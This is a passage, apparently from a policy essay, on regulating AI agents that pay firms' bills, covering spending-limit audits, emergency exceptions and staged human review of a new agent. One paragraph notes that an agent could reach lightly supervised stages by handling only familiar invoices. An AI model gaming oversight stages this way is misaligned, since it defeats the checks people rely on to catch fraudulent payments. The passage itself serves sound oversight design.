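- The classes carry the year 2027, and the regulator reviews them in 2031 with a double-coded sample.

A firm that wants a limit slightly above €1,000 would usually no longer lower it to €1,000. A firm that splits a €4,000 bill among four agents would have to register €4,000 and accept a yearly audit, or lie and risk the fine.

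In the example of 1,000 firms, both rules would lead to about 650 audits a year, so auditors would have about as much work as before. Under the new rule, some of those audits would go to firms with limits between €1,000 and €1,750, where the old rule left a gap.

The rule would be harsh in emergencies. If suppliers threatened to stop deliveries and the clerk let the agent pay any amount until that evening, the firm would certainly be audited. The regulator could allow two such days a year if the firm reported each one by the next working day. Some firms would use both days every year whether or not they needed them, but the regulator would at least be able to see this.

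A firm could also adapt Utah's stages for a new agent. The clerk would approve each of the first 100 bills before payment, review the next 400 after payment, and then check a weekly sample. As with Doctronic's drugs, the firm should count each type of bill separately, or the agent could reach the later stages by handling only invoices from three familiar suppliers. A doctor who notices a bad prescription the next day can call the patient, but the money from a fraudulent payment may be gone by then. The clerk should therefore still approve any payment to a new supplier or a new account in advance, however good the agent's record is.
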